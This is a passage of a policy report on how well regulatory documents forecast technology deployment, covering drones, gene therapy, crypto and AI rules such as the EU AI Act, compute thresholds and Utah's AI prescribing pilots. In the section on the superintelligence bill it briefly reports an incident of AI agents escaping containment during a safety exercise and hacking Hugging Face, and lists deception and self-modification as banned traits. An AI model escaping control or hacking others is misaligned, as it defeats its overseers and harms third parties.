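| Technology | Technical maturity | Publicity | Lobbying | Accidents and scandals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | Strong for 2013 | Strong for 2016 | Mixed | Strong for binding acts |
| Drones | Strong for 2007 | Weak | Affected the content of rules more than their timing | Weak |
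| Gene therapy | Strong, if measured by trials | Weak | Too little evidence | Strong |
| Cryptocurrency | Weak | Strong for stablecoins | Plausible for the 2025 law | Mixed |
| Nanotechnology | Weak | Strong for the first study | Slowed the rules | None |

Testing of autonomous vehicles prompted NHTSA's 2013 statement. Google had also lobbied for Nevada's 2011 law, so the effects of testing and lobbying cannot be separated at the state level. Publicity better explains the confident tone of the January 2016 statement, because the technology was still years from public service. Industry support was not enough to pass the 2017 bill on exemptions, which the Senate never voted on. Crashes best explain the 2021 reporting order.

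Drones already worked when the FAA wrote its 2007 notice, and the agency was reacting to growing demand from operators. After 2012 it was working to a timetable set by Congress, which it followed badly. It is less clear why Congress acted in 2012, and the evidence is too thin to say how much was due to the drone industry and how much to the military's experience with the aircraft. Amazon and Wing later helped design the rule for long-range flight, but their influence hasn't kept it on schedule. Petitions for exemptions are weak evidence of what caused the earlier rule, because most businesses filed them only after the FAA had granted the first exemptions.

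The clearest evidence comes from gene therapy. The FDA issued documents soon after the first trials began, then again after Jesse Gelsinger's death and the leukemia cases in trial participants. It published more during the field's slump than during its boom, the opposite of what we would expect if the agency were responding to publicity. The requirement for prior approval explains much of this pattern. There is too little evidence on lobbying to assess its influence.

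Officials first wrote about cryptocurrency because banks and police were asking about a market that already existed. Technical maturity doesn't quite explain the timing, because the technology had worked since 2009. Scandal explains Japan's licensing law, which followed the collapse of Mt. Gox, better than it explains the American law, which Congress passed three years after TerraUSD failed. Libra's publicity best explains regulators' sudden interest in stablecoins. Campaign money may have helped pass the American law in 2025, but the industry also had a friendly president and a large existing market.

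Publicity about nanotechnology came before government attention. In the spring of 2003, British newspapers ran stories about self-replicating machines and reported that Prince Charles was worried about the technology. In June the government commissioned the study that appeared a year later. Sunscreens with nanoscale particles had already been on sale for years without prompting a similar response. No major accident followed, and public interest faded, but the FDA and the EPA kept working on the subject, as Downs would have expected. Industry lobbying mostly worked against them and helped delay the EPA's reporting rule.

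## What the record means for reading AI policy signals

Officials have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) through draft laws, computing thresholds and permits, and two members of Congress have proposed a ban. Permits for named products have been the most reliable signs of what companies were about to offer, but they give little warning. Most of the laws and thresholds followed models that people were already using. The proposed ban would cover a technology nobody has built yet and some that companies already sell.

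### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. The company behind an ordinary chatbot would mainly have had to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine.

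A general-purpose model can write an essay, a contract or a computer program, so it didn't fit the EU AI Act's original scheme, which classified systems by intended purpose. Legislators added rules for such models largely because of ChatGPT, although member states had discussed the models earlier. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing their negotiations, circulated a text that mentioned general-purpose AI, mainly to exempt it. The duties in the final law came later. The European Parliament voted for rules on these models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on a separate chapter that December.

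The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, with different parts applying from different dates. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of those dates through what the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls the first formal amendments to the act. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the EU wanted technical standards to be ready before enforcement began.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
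|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act was a poor guide to timing. Employers were already using hiring software when the Commission proposed rules for it, and those rules will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. The draft covered the topics the EU went on to regulate, except for general-purpose models, which became the most important topic.

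### Chatbots

ChatGPT launched to the public on November 30, 2022, and had an estimated 100 million users about two months later. Officials had already written about chatbots. Since July 2019, California had required companies to disclose when they used a bot to sell something or influence a vote. In October 2022, the White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which focused on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, credit and health care.

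Whether this case counts as a hit or a miss depends on how broadly we define the technology. Officials were years early if we mean AI in general. A chatbot that can discuss almost anything is better counted as a miss, because the earlier documents covered simple bots, automated decisions or models that officials meant to exempt. The broad definition makes almost any forecast look good, because some form of AI was bound to reach the public.

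Once people were using ChatGPT, officials responded faster than they had to drones or nanotechnology. Italy's data protection authority restricted it after four months, using existing privacy law, and lifted the restriction about four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. China's binding rules on generative AI took effect 258 days after ChatGPT's release, and US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI after 334 days. The Italian case resembles the US Treasury's 2013 guidance on virtual currency, which also applied a general law to a product that the law didn't mention.

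### Computing thresholds

Training an AI model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, and that number is a rough measure of how capable the model will be. Biden's order of October 30, 2023 required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

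A training run on 20,000 chips, each doing a quadrillion (10¹⁵) useful operations per second, would pass the European threshold in about six days and the American one in about 58.

Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated the computing power used to train publicly disclosed models. Its list of large models runs to about mid-2025.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
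| Date officials settled on it | October 2023 | December 2023 |
| First model on the list to pass it | Grok-3, released February 2025 | GPT-4, released March 2023 |
| Models on the list above it | At least 2 | 33 |
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | Applies since August 2025 |

The European threshold was already out of date as a forecast when negotiators agreed on it, because GPT-4 had been on sale for nine months. The American threshold was an example of early attention. It was almost five times GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and no model on the list passed it for another 16 months. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out four weeks after President Donald Trump revoked the order, although xAI must have done much of the training before the revocation.

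The Commerce Department published a draft rule in September 2024 to make the reporting regular, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. Nearly nine in ten of the Interior Department's draft rules became final, but that rate is a poor guide to a draft that depends on an order the next president opposes.

These counts are uncertain. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI often infers the amount of computing from a model's test scores, and such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10²⁵. If that is too high by the average error, the true figure is about 0.7 × 10²⁵, below the European threshold. Epoch AI also found 22 models that might be above the threshold, but it couldn't tell with confidence.

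The number of models above each threshold must be much higher by now, but nobody outside the companies can count them exactly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent. It also finds that the computing power behind notable models has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, or tenfold in just under two years. A threshold that only the largest model reaches will therefore cover many models two or three years later. California used a threshold of 10²⁶ in a law that took effect in January 2026, when at least two models had already passed it.

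Thresholds also miss some capable models. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which did about as well on many tests as models on Epoch AI's list. Training it took only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold.

### Permits for medical AI

The earliest device on the FDA's list of authorized AI-enabled medical devices dates from 1995, and the agency authorized ten in the first ten years but 253 in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The list had reached 1,614 devices by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

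For an individual product, the FDA's list of authorized AI devices is about the best sign of deployment available, since a company can't legally sell a device that needs authorization without it. The list is a weaker guide to new kinds of medical AI. When it had 1,247 devices, 96 percent had come through the route in which a company shows that its product resembles one already on sale. *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, an article on AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists, describes a July 2026 study that found the list's growth concentrated in specialties that rely on images.

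As of September 2026, no device on the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* used generative AI or a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. The FDA had expected such devices. In a July 2025 copy of the list, it encouraged companies to include details in their public summaries that would help it identify products based on language models in a future update. By September 2026, people had been asking general chatbots about their symptoms for almost four years, a use not recorded in any permit.

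Utah has moved faster than the FDA. In 2024 its legislature created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to relax a state rule for a company. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one named company, one product and one set of tasks for up to 12 months, and is not an endorsement. The agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement, and the office can grant up to two 12-month extensions.

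The first medical agreement went to Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises on doctors' licenses, complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterward. It strongly recommended suspending the program, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The office now consults a working group from the board. It has also tightened Doctronic's terms by requiring doctors to check the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines in advance, instead of the first 250 in total.

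On October 5, 2026 a startup called Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer questions and photograph their faces, and the AI chooses from an approved list of creams and gels. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
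|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterward, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No limit announced | A 10 percent monthly sample, plus every side effect or case passed to a doctor | Until the pilot ends |

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It could reach the third stage on December 28, 2026 at the earliest. Meeting the safety target wouldn't rule out rare harm. If none of 500 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 170, which is a bigger concern for stronger drugs than for acne creams.

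The agreement predicted the start of the service but gave almost no warning. Nolla is running a pilot, so AI prescribing doesn't yet count as deployed. With both extensions, the pilot could last until October 2029, and after that Utah would have to change its rules for the service to continue. The office can't change them itself, so the next strong sign would be a bill in the legislature or a new rule from the licensing division.

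In about a year, Utah went from letting an AI renew prescriptions to letting one write them. Each agreement loosened a limit after the state had seen earlier results, as advocates of adaptive regulation recommend. The sequence is therefore a better sign of wider AI prescribing than either agreement alone.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

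The bill would also ban AI systems with any of six "precursor" traits, some of which companies already advertise. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Another trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Reason's opinion piece *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors themselves said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would ban existing products.

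This makes it a poor forecast of superintelligence. The traits describe what AI can already do, and the sponsors learned about them mostly from the same public evidence as everyone else. Someone who wants to know how close superintelligence is should look at that evidence directly. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

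The bill is more informative about politics. Sanders had referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So the proposal followed an alarm, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) took the proposal as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive policy, even if the bill fails.

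The proposed ban probably won't pass in its present form. Trump has said the US should keep its lead over China in superintelligence, and the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors, declined to endorse the ban. Sanders's earlier bill to halt data center construction went to a committee in March (U.S. Senate (2026)). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Casar wants the next Congress to consider a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

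Libra is a reason not to dismiss such proposals completely, but it depended on partners that senators could threaten. AI companies already have paying customers and don't need a regulator's approval for most of what they sell.

If Congress ever passed the bill, official documents would become much better signs of coming AI systems, because companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. Forecasters could then follow applications for frontier models, as they can for gene therapies.

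### Counting bills, searches and lobbyists

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and 38 states adopted about 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Roughly one bill in ten became law, far below the completion rate for Interior's draft rules. The rate is far lower in Congress. As of February 2026, bills on AI scams and on federal officials' use of AI-generated content had not advanced past introduction, according to a tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026). The best-known exception is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes.

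The AI laws that do pass mostly concern things people already use. Utah's AI office lists four that it has supported since 2024, covering disclosure of AI use in regulated occupations, mental health chatbots, AI in consumer sales, and fake intimate images. All four uses existed before the laws. The mental health chatbot law also gave companies a clear legal path, so it may have helped those products spread.

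Counting documents can't settle whether regulation follows public attention. One analysis combined a global database of news coverage with Google search data and a hand-compiled list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. AI regulatory events rose from an average of 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to one a month afterward, and news coverage and searches rose too. Once the analysis accounted for searches, the amount of news coverage didn't improve its predictions of regulation. But it couldn't determine whether public attention leads to regulation or whether attention, new AI products and laws were all rising together.

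The record is hard to interpret because nearly everything changed at once. If searches, news and laws all jump after one product launch, ten years of monthly data contain only one test. A forecaster could learn more by finding uses of AI that drew heavy publicity without any new capability, or new capabilities that few people noticed, and checking which ones officials wrote about.

After ChatGPT, the number of companies that reported lobbying on AI also grew, from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. OpenAI's federal lobbying costs rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but that covers all its lobbying, including on taxes and privacy. The companies were lobbying to protect products they already sold, so their spending is little help in predicting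 new ones.

Money hasn't guaranteed results either. In 2025 large technology companies supported a federal measure to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The next month AI investors and executives launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments.

### Rules for reading a new document

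A forecaster should first ask whether the law forbids the use until a regulator agrees. If it does, as with acne prescriptions, the absence of a permit means routine use is still some way off. If it doesn't, the absence of official documents reveals very little about when deployment will happen. The makers of Bitcoin, nanoparticle sunscreens and ChatGPT all released them without waiting for an official document about them.

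A permit for a named company's product, like Waymo's in San Francisco, deserves far more weight than a general statement. The permit's conditions matter too, because a 12-month pilot may never lead to routine use. The tone of a signal also matters, since the 2019 letters about Libra named a product but were signs that it would fail.

Many regulatory documents describe a market that already exists. Signs of this include a transition period that lets companies keep operating while they prepare to comply, like the one in the EU's crypto law, as well as questions from banks or the police and orders to report accidents. Such a document is evidence that use has grown large enough to worry officials, and it can be useful to an investor who hadn't noticed the market.

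Forecasters should treat official dates as the earliest plausible ones. The FAA missed all five of its drone deadlines. Dates are more reliable when rules take effect automatically, without waiting for an agency to finish its work, but the EU still postponed one of the AI Act's automatic dates by 16 months. Before relying on such a date, a forecaster should check whether the technical standards needed to apply the rule are ready.

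Counting regulatory documents was misleading for both gene therapy and self-driving cars, so it is better to compare successive documents to see what changed. When a regulator raises a limit or drops a requirement, it has usually seen evidence that outsiders haven't. After the FDA moved some types of medical device to a less strictly regulated class, patent filings for them tripled.

Applied to the AI documents, the first three rules give these readings:

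| Document | Does the use need prior approval? | Does the document name a product? | Were people already using the technology? | What to expect from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU proposal, 2021 | Mostly no | No | Yes for hiring software, no for general chatbots | Years of negotiation and little information about new products |
| US computing threshold, 2023 | No | No | No models that large yet | Larger models, on no particular date |
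| EU computing threshold, 2023 | No | No | Yes | Duties for models already on sale |
| FDA device authorization | Yes | Yes | Usually, in a similar device | Sales soon, of a product like existing ones |
| Utah acne agreement, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | A pilot at once, and wider use only if Utah changes its rules |
| Superintelligence ban, 2026 | No | No | Yes for some precursor traits | More bills, and little information about superintelligence |

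These rules come from a small number of cases and a few famous failures, so they are better for ranking documents than for calculating probabilities. The distinction between permits and general statements has the best support. The advice about loosened limits rests mainly on evidence from medical devices, and AI could turn out differently.

### Whether AI is too general or too fast

AI isn't a single technology like a drone. It includes self-driving cars, chatbots and software that reads X-rays, and no document could predict the deployment of all of them. Nanotechnology had the same problem. The comparison with earlier technologies is still useful for particular uses of AI. Robotaxis, for example, fit the pattern of the other technologies that needed a legal path.

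Permits will undercount the use of general-purpose AI models in medicine, a problem the older technologies didn't create. A drone company has to buy aircraft and win permission before it can deliver medicines, but a person with a chatbot can ask it for medical advice without anyone releasing a new product. Nolla needs Utah's agreement to prescribe an acne cream, while someone who describes the same rash to a chatbot and then buys a cream off the shelf needs no permit. The same undercounting is probable in law and finance, where licensed professionals also do much of the work.

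The other objection is that AI improves too quickly for lead times of seven or 26 years to mean anything. Faster progress should shorten engineering, but it may shorten approval much less. Suppose a product would normally need six years of engineering and then two years to win approval. If AI made the engineering four times faster, the total would fall from eight years to three and a half. Approval would then take more than half of that time instead of a quarter, and permits would be more useful to forecasters.

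The FDA's list fits this argument, since language models have improved greatly since 2022 and the agency had still not authorized a device that uses one. This is limited evidence, because companies may not have applied and some software that only advises doctors falls outside the legal definition of a device.

General documents go out of date sooner when AI develops quickly, as happened with the American computing threshold. A forecaster using one should check which models have been released since it was published.
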